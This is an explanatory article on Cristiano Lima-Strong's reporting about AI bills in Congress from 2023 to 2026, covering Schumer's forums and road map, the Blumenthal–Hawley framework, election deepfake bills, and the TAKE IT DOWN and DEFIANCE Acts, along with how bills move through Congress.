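# Cristiano Lima-Strong's reporting on AI bills in Congress

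## Lima-Strong's work and how Congress makes a law on AI

Cristiano Lima-Strong is a journalist who covers technology policy in the United States, especially how Congress deals with technology companies. He has written for the political news outlet Politico, The Washington Post, and, since 2025, Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy. From 2023 to the end of 2026, members of Congress wrote many bills on artificial intelligence. Congress passed a few narrow measures but no comprehensive AI law, meaning a single federal statute that sets general rules for the companies that develop AI or the people who use it. Lima-Strong followed much of this effort closely, often when a proposal was still only a draft or a senator's stated intention.

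### From Morning Tech to Tech Policy Press

Lima-Strong joined Politico in 2016 as a senior web producer and later covered breaking news, according to the staff page Politico's *Cristiano Lima*. In May 2018 Politico gave him Morning Tech, its newsletter for people who work on technology policy (Roush (2018), *Politico taps Lima to write tech newsletter*). He was covering AI by 2019, when he reported on House hearings on pausing the use of facial recognition, an idea with some support in both parties, as he recalled on a podcast with his editor Justin Hendrix (Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025), *Will a Moratorium on State AI Laws Advance in the US Senate?*).

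The Washington Post had started a rival newsletter, The Technology 202, in December 2018. Its founding writer, Cat Zakrzewski, moved to a reporting job in June 2021 (Roush, 2021, *Washington Post names Zakrzewski its tech policy reporter*), and Lima-Strong took over that July. By April 2022 the newsletter had more than 100,000 subscribers. In a Talking Biz News interview marking that milestone, he named the three biggest areas to watch in technology policy: antitrust law, the Biden administration's new enforcers, and the harms of social media. He did not include AI in the list, which came seven months before ChatGPT's release.

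Will Oremus, another Post reporter, later joined him as co-writer, and the newsletter became Tech Brief. Tech Policy Press hired Lima-Strong as an associate editor in February 2025 (Roush (2025), in *Washington Post's Lima-Strong joining Tech Policy Press*), and its contributor page, *Cristiano Lima-Strong*, now gives his title as senior editor. Finding his work requires searching two names, because he was Cristiano Lima at Politico and at the Post in 2022 and 2023, but Lima-Strong by the time he changed jobs in 2025.

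### What a policy newsletter records

Reporters usually write a news story about a bill after an event, such as a vote or a signing, but a daily policy newsletter goes out even when there hasn't been one. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post's newsletter brand, 202, is outgrowing the inbox*, the Post built its "202" newsletters for Washington insiders and news junkies. These readers want to know what might happen next, so the writer follows drafts, sponsors and committee chairs' plans well before a vote.

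In a July 2023 edition, *Senators look to tuck AI, social media into huge defense bill*, Lima (2023) sifted hundreds of proposed amendments to the annual defense bill, which the Senate was about to debate. He asked congressional aides, advocates and people in industry which ones they were watching, and warned that senators never discuss the vast majority of such amendments on the floor. The resulting list is very useful for anyone trying to work out later which senator wanted what, though a general newspaper has little reason to print proposals so unlikely to be debated.

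Sometimes the news is a change in a powerful person's tone rather than a vote. In March 2026, a successor newsletter at the Post, by other writers, led with a statement from Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, that she was open to working on a federal AI standard (AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026)). Other newsletters track the progress of individual bills. Axios (2025), for example, listed the issue, current status and next step for each one.

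Each edition of The Technology 202 opened with a lead item, followed by short digests of other news and a "daybook" of the day's hearings and speeches. On June 21, 2023, *The AI debate is sweeping through the federal government* (Lima, 2023) listed in its daybook an 11:15 a.m. speech on AI by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The next day's lead item analyzed the speech. Only the lead items are good evidence of what Lima-Strong himself found out, because the digests mostly summarize other people's reporting. For instance, the July 2023 edition's item on a data broker bill summarized reporting by Tonya Riley at CyberScoop.

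Even those mix reporting with interpretation. In *Schumer's AI game plan, by the numbers*, Lima (2023) counted words in the transcript of Schumer's speech and found 22 uses of "innovation" and six of "risk" or "risks" combined. Anyone with the transcript can check those counts, but his suggestion that they hinted at where the Senate was heading was an inference. The complaint that Schumer was passing over work already done on AI's harms came from Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Tech Policy Press makes it somewhat easier to tell reporting from interpretation by labeling each article "News", "Analysis", "Transcript", or "Perspective" for opinion.

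In the same 2023 edition, the Post disclosed that its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon and that its interim chief executive sat on Amazon's board. The disclosure came directly after a quotation from TechNet, a trade group that includes Amazon. A day earlier, it had appeared in an item about a Senate investigation of Amazon's warehouses. The disclosure mattered because Amazon had a direct stake in the rules under discussion, but it is not evidence that the ownership changed the coverage. Advertising raises a similar question at other outlets. A Morning Tech edition from November 2025, years after Lima-Strong had left, reported on White House plans to override state AI rules under a banner naming its sponsor, the "Don't Break What Works" project (Politico's *For Saudi Arabia data centers are the new oil* (2025)).

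### One bill, from draft to signature

This kind of reporting is written for readers who already know how a bill moves through Congress. Suppose a Democratic senator and a Republican senator want to require companies that build foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) to report serious accidents to the Commerce Department.

**Framework or draft.** The senators might begin with a framework, which states what a law should contain but has no legal force. Or they might publish a discussion draft, which is bill text that they release for comment before formally introducing it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

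The two senators could easily fall out at this point, most likely over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Even if they agree on all the wording about accidents, they may disagree over whether California can require more. A federal statute can preempt state rules by replacing them with a national rule, or it can forbid states to act and set no national rule. Lima-Strong drew this distinction on the 2025 podcast, noting that a proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years set no federal standard. He also said that Republicans had sought preemption in data privacy bills for years, and that none of those bills had become law.

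**Introduction.** If they stay together, they introduce the bill, which is easy because any senator can do it. The bill gets a number and goes to a committee, probably Commerce. The law firm Steptoe lists active AI bills in its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). A bill can stay on a list like that for two years without a vote, and every unfinished bill expires when the Congress that produced it ends. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors of any bill still pending then will have to start again.

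Congressional committees also have just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s, according to Lenhart's (2026) opinion piece, *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*. Lenhart blames the shortage of experts for narrow bills and for text that lobbyists heavily influence. The staffing figure is easier to accept than the causal claim, because both problems could have other causes. But a 269-page draft on a technical subject is a lot of work for a small staff.

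A bill normally advances only if the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair decides when to hold the markup and which bills are on the agenda, which is why newsletters pay so much attention to chairs. In July 2024 Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, told reporters that she wanted to mark up a privacy bill and some AI bills at the end of the month. Axios (2024) reported that she had not scheduled the meeting and would not name the AI bills, and that disagreements between the parties and between the two chambers were slowing everything down. Having a Republican co-sponsor does not help a bill that the chair leaves off the agenda. A markup can also end a partnership between sponsors. If the committee adds a right for injured people to sue, for example, the Republican sponsor might stop supporting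 her own bill.

The bill now needs time on the Senate floor, which the majority leader largely controls. It can pass quickly if no senator objects. AI bills about a single harm do pass this way, as the DEFIANCE Act, on AI-enabled sexual exploitation, did in January 2026 (Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). But this bill would probably draw an objection, because it would require the country's richest companies to report their accidents.

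The slow way is subject to the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. Ending debate requires a vote called cloture, which needs three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 votes, so 41 senators can stop a bill that a majority supports (Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*). In 2026 Republicans held 53 seats (Phillips (2026), in *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate*). If all 47 other senators and ten Republicans backed the accident bill, it would have 57 votes and still fail.

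Democrats gained nine seats in the November 2026 midterm elections and will control the new Senate, but they are still four short of 60. A simple majority could change the 60-vote rule by setting a new precedent. Democrats did that for most presidential nominees in 2013 and Republicans did it for Supreme Court nominees in 2017, but ordinary bills still need 60 votes. Schumer, whose colleagues kept him as Democratic leader on December 1, has refused since the election to commit either way, and the party is divided, according to Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*. For now, anyone drafting an AI bill for 2027 should assume that it needs Republican votes.

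If the accident bill gets its 60 votes and passes the Senate, it largely starts over in the House, with another committee and another set of leaders. It would need only a simple majority there, so the greater risk is that the House never votes on it. The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate unanimously but still had to wait for the House. In April 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, was also waiting for a House vote. It had cleared a House committee, and Axios listed it as a priority for both the Speaker and the House majority leader. It became law the following month. Leadership support very likely helped, though the two bills also differ in other ways.

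The House and Senate must also approve identical text. If the House adds preemption to the accident bill, the Senate must either accept the change or negotiate a common version with the House, and both chambers then vote on the result. The Democratic sponsor may end up opposing it.

The president can sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. According to the flow chart by Heitshusen, Manning and Hutchinson of the Congressional Research Service, a bill that the president neither signs nor vetoes within ten days becomes law only if Congress is in session. A bill that reaches the White House in the last days of a Congress can therefore fail because the president took no action.

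### Routes around the usual order

Many bills never follow this sequence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). When technology bills depart from it, lawmakers most often attach them to legislation that Congress feels it has to pass, such as the defense bill. In the July 2023 edition, Lima called the defense bill one of the most effective ways for lawmakers to get their proposals passed. Broader packages on privacy, competition and AI had languished at the time.

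The AI provisions on his list were modest. The four that Schumer had placed in the manager's amendment, the bundle of changes most likely to survive, would have:

- required financial regulators to report on their own use of AI
- set up a Defense Department program to reward people who find flaws in its AI tools
- required a Defense Department report on sharing data for AI
- told the department to coordinate risk studies with other agencies

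None of these provisions put a duty on a private AI developer. Provisions attached to a defense bill have to be small enough that nobody fights over them, and they still have to survive negotiations with the House. A comprehensive law would have trouble meeting these conditions.

The other way around the usual process is reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. A party that controls both chambers can use it without any votes from the other party. The accident bill's Republican and Democratic sponsors would then lose their main selling point, because nobody would need their bipartisan coalition.

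The Byrd rule limits this shortcut by letting senators strike from a reconciliation bill any provision that has no real budget effect. Punchbowl News summarized the rule as requiring most provisions to primarily affect revenue or spending. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its procedures, judges whether a provision qualifies.

House Republicans tried to meet the test in 2025 by tying their ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to money for modernizing the Commerce Department's computer systems. Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Rounds, who backed the idea, told Punchbowl News they were not sure it complied. Lima-Strong pointed out on the podcast that the majority could override the parliamentarian, as it had recently done, but that states might then be able to sue. The accident bill would have an even weaker case for meeting the test, because requiring companies to file reports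 involves almost no federal money.

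## 2023 and 2024: Schumer's plan, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the Senate road map

The Senate's first large effort at a comprehensive AI law began without a bill, in a speech Schumer gave on June 21, 2023, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said Congress needed a framework for AI and a new way of working on it. He called the framework SAFE Innovation, with SAFE standing for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security covered American jobs as well as foreign threats, and foundations meant democracy and elections. Explainability meant that users should be able to find out, in simple terms, why an AI system gave one answer rather than another. The new way of working was a series of "AI Insight Forums", where experts would talk to senators at greater length than a hearing allows.

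### Counting Schumer's words

Lima analyzed the speech in the Post's newsletter the next morning. He counted 22 uses of "innovation", six of "risk" or "risks" and only two of "dangers". Schumer used "innovation" five more times in the interview that followed. His memo on the plan was less lopsided, with seven mentions of innovation and four of risk or harm.

Lima also gathered reactions to the speech. Winters, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told him that many people were defining innovation as "pushing out more products and getting more contracts" while the harms continued. In a press statement, Linda Moore, the chief executive of TechNet, took up another of the speech's themes, competition with China, and argued that America had to lead in developing AI responsibly.

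A recount of the transcript that CSIS (2023) published gives the same totals of 22, six and two. But three of the 22 mentions of innovation are just the name of the plan, and two of the six uses of "risk" are verbs, as when Schumer warned that without guardrails "we risk living in a total free-for-all". He used "guardrails" six times, which the tally does not include. Several of the mentions of innovation also come in sentences about why safety matters, because Schumer argued that innovation would slow or stop if people thought AI was unsafe.

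The count is decent evidence of which word Schumer wanted his audience to remember, but poor evidence of how strict a law he would have accepted, because counting single words can miss a demanding proposal. In the same speech he said that Congress needed to require companies to develop systems that could explain their answers to ordinary users. That would be hard to do, since he also admitted that even experts often could not explain those answers.

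Lima's findings about what Schumer left out are sturdier. The address contained no explicit mention of the European Union, whose AI rules were much further along than anything in Congress. When the moderator raised them afterward, Schumer replied that no foreign proposal had really captured the world's imagination. (The newsletter's quotation of this answer differs slightly from the transcript, though the sense is the same.)

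Lima also noticed that Schumer named 13 other senators as allies, committee leaders or important voices on AI, but none of the AI bills that they and others had already introduced, including bills to set privacy standards and check algorithms for bias. Schumer said that Congress was in many ways "starting from scratch", the attitude that Winters complained about. He may have left the bills out simply to avoid annoying other senators by praising one colleague's bill while launching a bipartisan effort. Still, the majority leader was starting a new process without committing himself to any existing text.

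### Altman asks for a license

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already made a far more specific proposal than anything in the speech. On May 16, 2023, he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. Under his proposal, the licensing agency could also revoke a license, according to Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress*. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its top Republican.

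Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus covered the hearing in *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause ‘harm to the world’*. They described a warm reception for Altman and some openness in both parties to a new agency, but they also gave reasons it might fail. Earlier attempts to create a technology regulator had languished, and Republicans are generally wary of expanding government. Hawley himself warned that companies might capture the agency, so that it served the industry it was supposed to regulate.

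The reporters also noted limits to Altman's support for regulation. He sidestepped a suggestion that companies should have to be open about their training data, and he would not promise Senator Marsha Blackburn that OpenAI would leave artists' copyrighted work out of its models. The friendly hearing therefore showed agreement that some rules were needed, but much less agreement on rules that would burden OpenAI.

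### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Despite his worry about capture, Hawley joined Blumenthal in September 2023 in proposing an independent body to oversee AI. In *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*, Kang (2023) reported for The New York Times that the senators drew their five-part framework from two hearings, including Altman's, and planned to turn it into bills.

Licensing was the most ambitious part of the framework. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with the oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data properly and report adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit license applicants. The senators also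 suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules.

Under the framework, a company that had trained a successor to GPT-4 would need a license before selling it, and could presumably lose that license if it hid a serious failure. A shop that used the model to answer customers' questions would probably not need one, although the framework left a lot of room for argument about where to draw the line. GPT-4 was only an example, so a bill would have needed to define which models required a license, perhaps by computing power or by what a model could do, and companies just above the line would have fought over the definition.

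The framework's section on legal accountability included a private right of action, which would have let injured people sue AI companies directly instead of waiting for a regulator to act. People could have sued when an AI system breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harms, according to Conventus Law. If a hiring tool illegally screened out older applicants, for example, one of them could have sued the developer even if the oversight body had decided the case was too small to pursue.

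The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. This provision of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. If someone posts a lie about a neighbor on a social network, the neighbor can usually sue the author but not the network. If a chatbot makes up the lie, it is less clear who the author is, and without the clarification a developer might argue that it was only passing on other people's words. Removing that defense would not by itself create a new right to sue. The framework needed both provisions because the neighbor would still need some other law, such as defamation law, to bring the case.

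On national security, the senators proposed export controls, sanctions and other legal limits on transferring AI technology to adversary nations, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). Their licensing proposal would have restricted what companies could release at home.

The two remaining parts covered transparency, including about data, and consumer protection, especially for children. The transparency part touched on the subject Altman had avoided in May.

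### For and against licensing

The main argument for licensing is that it lets the government require testing before an AI system is released, whereas a lawsuit compensates people after the system has done harm. This matters most for the worst accidents, where compensation would come too late or the company could not afford to pay it. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, endorsed licenses for advanced general-purpose models and urged lawmakers to write licensing into law. The same article quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling the framework "a strong and positive step".

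IBM and Google had argued against a new oversight office, Kang reported. Christina Montgomery, who testified for IBM beside Altman in May, wanted the government to regulate AI "at the point of risk", according to the Associated Press' *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). She meant rules for particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. A bank using a model to decide on loans would face strict rules that would not apply to a novelist using the same model. She allowed that some types of AI might need licenses, Axios (2023) reported, but she opposed a new agency.

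The framework partly matched IBM's position by singling out high-risk uses such as facial recognition, but it differed in that it would have required a license for general-purpose models however people used them. IBM's approach works well when the danger comes from a known use in an industry that already has a regulator. It works less well if a model can help with something dangerous that no customer has disclosed, because the developer will already have released the model.

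The support from Altman and Smith doesn't answer Hawley's separate objection about capture. Large companies can afford auditors and compliance staff, so a licensing system might protect them from smaller rivals. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* also raised a legal problem, because the First Amendment protects computer code as speech and it was unclear how a license to develop models would fit with that.

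Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress never enacted the framework. Blumenthal and Hawley returned to AI with bills in 2025 and 2026. By then, the Commerce chair, Ted Cruz, was pushing for a "light" regulatory touch, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

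### Nine closed forums

Schumer held his first Insight Forum on September 13, 2023, a day after Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on their framework. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Altman and other executives came, along with labor, civil rights and consumer advocates. When Schumer asked whether the government should intervene in AI, everyone on the panel of more than 20 raised a hand. But Zakrzewski, Lima and DiMolfetta (2023) reported in a Post story, which the Press Herald also ran, that there was little apparent agreement on what Congress should do.

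The question was so broad that the show of hands could hardly have gone any other way. Guests disagreed about the harder question of who should regulate AI. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to rely on existing ones such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. They also disagreed about open-source models, whose code anyone can download and change. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology told the room that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Meta's LLaMA 2, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet.

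Schumer had closed most of the meeting to the press, so the reporters relied on two anonymous sources for that exchange. Harris later criticized Meta's release in a statement, and Meta declined to comment. The reporting is valuable because the public would otherwise have missed the dispute, but readers can't check it as they can the word counts from June.

Axios reported in *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* (2023) that senators had embarrassed themselves at earlier technology hearings and that a forum would let them ask basic questions without fear of looking ignorant, which was a reasonable argument for meeting in private. But Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that individual senators could not ask any questions during the morning session, which Schumer moderated. Jalonick and O'Brien reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (2023)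 that Hawley refused to attend. He had told Kang that technology executives already had too much influence in Schumer's private conversations and that the forum was "not a real hearing".

By December the Senate had held nine forums with 165 guests. Fortune (2023) called them a rare instance of bipartisan agreement and productivity. They brought the parties together to listen, but they took time. Axios had pointed out in July that Schumer's plan made a comprehensive bill unlikely to move before 2024.

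### The road map and the argument over delay

On May 15, 2024, Schumer and his three partners in the Senate AI Working Group, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich, released the 31-page *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. They recommended reaching $32 billion in nondefense AI funding by 2026. On regulation, they mostly asked Senate committees to consider problems and develop bills. They described their proposals as areas of consensus that merited bipartisan consideration and said the list was not exhaustive.

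The Post's story on the release survives in a copy on Digital Arizona News, *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*. The copy has no byline, so it isn't evidence of Lima-Strong's own work. The story reported that the senators had not mentioned open source, despite the argument about it at the first forum, and had largely left copyright questions to government agencies. Young defended the gaps, saying that where the group had needed vagueness to reach agreement, "we embrace vagueness".

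Many who had wanted rules were furious. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had taken part in the forums, told the Post that embracing vagueness amounted to accepting the status quo. Nik Marda of Mozilla did a word count and found that the road map mentioned "bias" as often as "space debris". Evan Greer, the director of the advocacy group Fight for the Future, said it read as if Altman and industry lobbyists had written it (Fight for the Future, *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman*, 2024). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute looked for legislative proposals and mostly found instructions to "send to committee to consider", according to The Hill's *How advocates reacted to Schumer's AI 'roadmap'*.

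They accused Schumer of spending a year on private meetings and then handing the work to committees that could have started without him. The Post also reported complaints that his initiative was drawing attention away from tougher proposals. Industry groups were much happier with the road map, and TechNet praised the research money. Some labor leaders liked it too, including Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, who called it an "important start".

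Schumer denied that he was "deferring or delaying". He said he had always thought that committees should take the next step, and that he expected a good number of them to produce bipartisan bills that could pass by the end of the year. The Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections on the day of the release. Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate's AI working group, told the Post that people who expected a comprehensive law were ignoring political realities and the real objectives of the forums. Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to Schumer, said the aim had been to satisfy the 80 percent of stakeholders in the middle. Samp had since lobbied for OpenAI and Babin for Adobe.

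The 2023 transcript helps settle part of this dispute. Schumer said then that committees must remain "the key drivers" of the Senate's work on AI, so he didn't invent that defense in 2024. Samp's account of the objectives is harder to accept. In the same speech, Schumer promised to "work very hard to come up with comprehensive legislation", though he warned that success was not guaranteed. He also said the right timeline was months, not years. Eleven months later, he had a list of topics for committees, and the Congress had less than eight months left, with an election in that time.

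It is unclear whether Schumer wanted that result. Adam Conner, a technology policy analyst, told GZERO Media in *Chuck Schumer’s light-touch plan for AI* that the road map was a thin result and left little time for AI legislation that year, but that it was "an open question" whether this had been the plan all along. The critics mostly argued from the outcome, which is weak evidence of intent. The delay still did harm, because senators with ambitious bills had good reason to wait and see what the majority leader would support.

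Samp's point about political realities is more convincing. Schumer's caucus had 51 seats, so a comprehensive bill would have needed at least nine Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Hawley was willing to support licensing, but nobody had identified the other eight.

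## 2023 to 2026: bills on deepfakes, elections and disclosure by AI companies

During and after Schumer's forums, members of Congress also wrote bills that each addressed a single problem. A senator could support a ban on fake campaign videos without deciding whether OpenAI needed a license. Even so, only one of the main bills on deepfakes, elections and disclosure has become law.

### Three bills on AI in elections

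*The dos and don'ts of campaigning with AI*, an early May 2024 edition of The Washington Post's Technology 202 newsletter, described political campaigns policing their own use of AI amid "a regulatory vacuum in Washington". The surviving copy has no byline, though it gives Lima-Strong's email address for news tips. It reported advice from Zinc Labs, a coalition of Democratic campaign veterans and left-leaning groups, that campaigns should have a person check everything AI produced and label AI-made content. Zinc Labs also advised them not to make audio or video imitating an opponent, or to dismiss a damaging video as AI-generated without evidence. The advice was voluntary and came from a Democratic-aligned group, so Republican campaigns had little reason to follow it.

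On May 15, the day Schumer released his road map, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills that would have turned some of this advice into law. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who chaired the committee, sponsored all three.

The strictest bill was the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Klobuchar had introduced in September 2023 with two Republicans, Hawley and Susan Collins, and two Democrats. It would have amended federal campaign law to ban distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio or visual media about candidates for federal office (U.S. Senate, *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, 2023). The sponsors had in mind media such as a fake recording of a Senate candidate admitting to a bribe.

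The second bill, which Klobuchar wrote with the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski, would have required a disclaimer on political ads made with AI. An ad with an AI-generated scene of a ruined city that nobody could mistake for a real event would probably have been legal under the first bill but would have needed a disclaimer under the second. The third bill would have required the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that helps states run elections, to write voluntary guidelines on AI for election officials. It would have imposed no requirements on campaigns or AI companies.

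The committee approved the ban and the disclaimer 9 to 2, along party lines, and the guidelines unanimously. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* noted that the guidelines bill, which restricted nothing, was the only one to win Republican votes. The other two bills had Republican co-sponsors, but Hawley, Collins and Murkowski did not sit on the committee. Bipartisan sponsorship is therefore a poor guide to how a committee will vote.

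### Fischer's objections

Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the top Republican on the committee, thought the first two bills covered too much speech and defined it too vaguely. She also wanted to leave the matter to the states, which run elections.

On July 31, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the ban without a roll-call vote, but Fischer's objection was enough to stop it. According to the Congressional Record, Fischer said she shared the concern about deepfakes, but that the bill was "overly broad" and would reach ads made with common image and video editing programs. She argued that its vague terms would chill protected speech, and complained that it recycled parts of the For the People Act, a Democratic elections bill that Republicans had opposed.

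The point about editing software is partly right. Many editing programs now use AI, so a campaign that brightened a photograph with one of them might wonder whether the law applied. But the ban covered only "materially deceptive" media, and a brighter photograph doesn't normally deceive anyone about what a candidate said or did. Other ads are harder to judge, for example one that uses AI to make an actor sound like a candidate while reading a statement the candidate really wrote. A cautious campaign might well drop such an ad, which is the chilling effect Fischer described.

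Klobuchar answered the objection about state control by telling the Senate that several conservative states had already passed laws on AI in political advertising, so the concern was not limited to Democrats. But she expected only about half the states to act, and said the country could not rely on "a patchwork of State laws" and companies' voluntary commitments (Congressional Record (2024)). This is a good argument for a federal rule on presidential campaigns, whose ads spread across every state. It does not answer the objection about speech, because a badly drafted definition would be just as vague in a federal law as in a state one.

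The Campaign Legal Center, an election law group, endorsed two of the bills, including the one that would require a disclaimer. It argued that AI abuses could violate voters' right to make informed decisions. A disclaimer is easier to defend than a ban because the ad can still run. But it does less to stop a campaign's anonymous supporters from spreading a fake, since they are unlikely to label it.

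All three bills expired in January 2025. Senators reintroduced the ban as S. 1213 on March 31, 2025, and its last recorded step is referral to the Rules Committee that day (Legisletter's *S. 1213*). In June 2026 Senator Jeff Merkley introduced a bill on the use of AI to spread disinformation about voting, Biometric Update reported. False statements about how to vote are easier to identify than misleading portrayals of candidates, because details such as whether a polling place is open can be checked. None of these bills became law before the November 2026 midterms.

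### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress moved much faster on sexual deepfakes. Klobuchar was also a lead sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, with Republican Ted Cruz. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid complaint.

If someone posts an AI-generated nude image of a teacher on a social network, prosecutors can charge the person who posted it. The teacher can also complain to the network, which then has two days to take the image down. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against a network that fails to do so. The teacher does not have to find out who made the image first, which matters because the person who posted it is often anonymous.

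According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the Senate passed the bill unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and more than 120 organizations and technology platforms supported it. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. Platforms had a year to set up their removal systems.

Although the vote was nearly unanimous, the removal rule was disputed. On a Lawfare podcast recorded while the bill awaited Trump's signature, host Renée DiResta said that nearly everyone favored the penalties, but even some of their strong supporters had concerns about the takedown provisions. One guest, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that lawmakers would copy the removal model for other kinds of content, where people agree much less about what should come down. She later argued in *Platforms Must Do More Than The Bare Minimum* (Branum, 2025) that ambiguous wording also left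 companies wide latitude in how they complied.

A year after the signing, The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) described an incentive for platforms to remove lawful images. A platform that is slow to remove an image risks an FTC case, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith has immunity. If an activist's opponent files a false complaint about an ordinary beach photograph, checking the complaint costs the platform money and deleting the photograph costs almost nothing, so a busy platform may delete it. Evidence of how often platforms do this would make the argument much stronger.

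### The DEFIANCE Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave victims no new right to sue the people who made the images. The DEFIANCE Act would give them that right. Its lead senators are Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican.

Under the bill, the victim could sue anyone who knowingly made a sexually explicit deepfake, shared it, asked for and received it, or held it intending to share it. The defendant must have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the victim did not consent. Labeling the image as fake would be no defense. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks the bill, puts the damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue after discovering the image or turning 18, whichever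 came later, and could use a pseudonym in court.

The two bills differ most when an image stays private. Say a man makes an explicit deepfake of a colleague and emails it to a friend who asked for it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover images in emails or direct messages, according to Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* (2026). Under the DEFIANCE Act, the colleague could sue both men if they knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented.

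The main objection came from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, who said in June 2024 that an earlier version was too broad and could lead to many lawsuits against platforms that were trying to remove deepfakes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, takes the opposite view of the present bill, saying it targets the people who make and spread the images and not the platforms. The requirement that a defendant act knowingly should protect a platform that doesn't know an image is there, but it gives less assurance to one that has received a complaint and not yet dealt with it.

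The Senate passed the earlier version unanimously in 2024, but the House did not act on it. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025, and the Senate passed the new version, also unanimously, on January 13, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported that the vote came during an uproar over sexual images on Elon Musk's social network X. Users had made the images with Grok, Musk's chatbot.

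Unanimous passage of this kind is weaker evidence of support than 100 senators voting yes. Semblen, which counts only members' own words, not their votes, found eight members of Congress on record in support and none against. The other 525 had said nothing that met its standard.

The House had not voted on the bill by December 2, 2026. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, leads it there with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, and it has nearly 60 co-sponsors. In July, four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential run in 2028 (Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026)). All four were anonymous, and people who want a bill to pass have an interest in embarrassing those blocking it. Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee,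 confirmed on the record that no committee action was planned, but he gave no such reason and called the bill "very important". Lee gave the claim some support when she said she had "growing concern" about the delay and did not think "that should be a barrier" to a vote.

Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a House vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on* (2026). If the House does not vote by January 3, the sponsors will have to begin a third time.

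### Why only one deepfake bill became law

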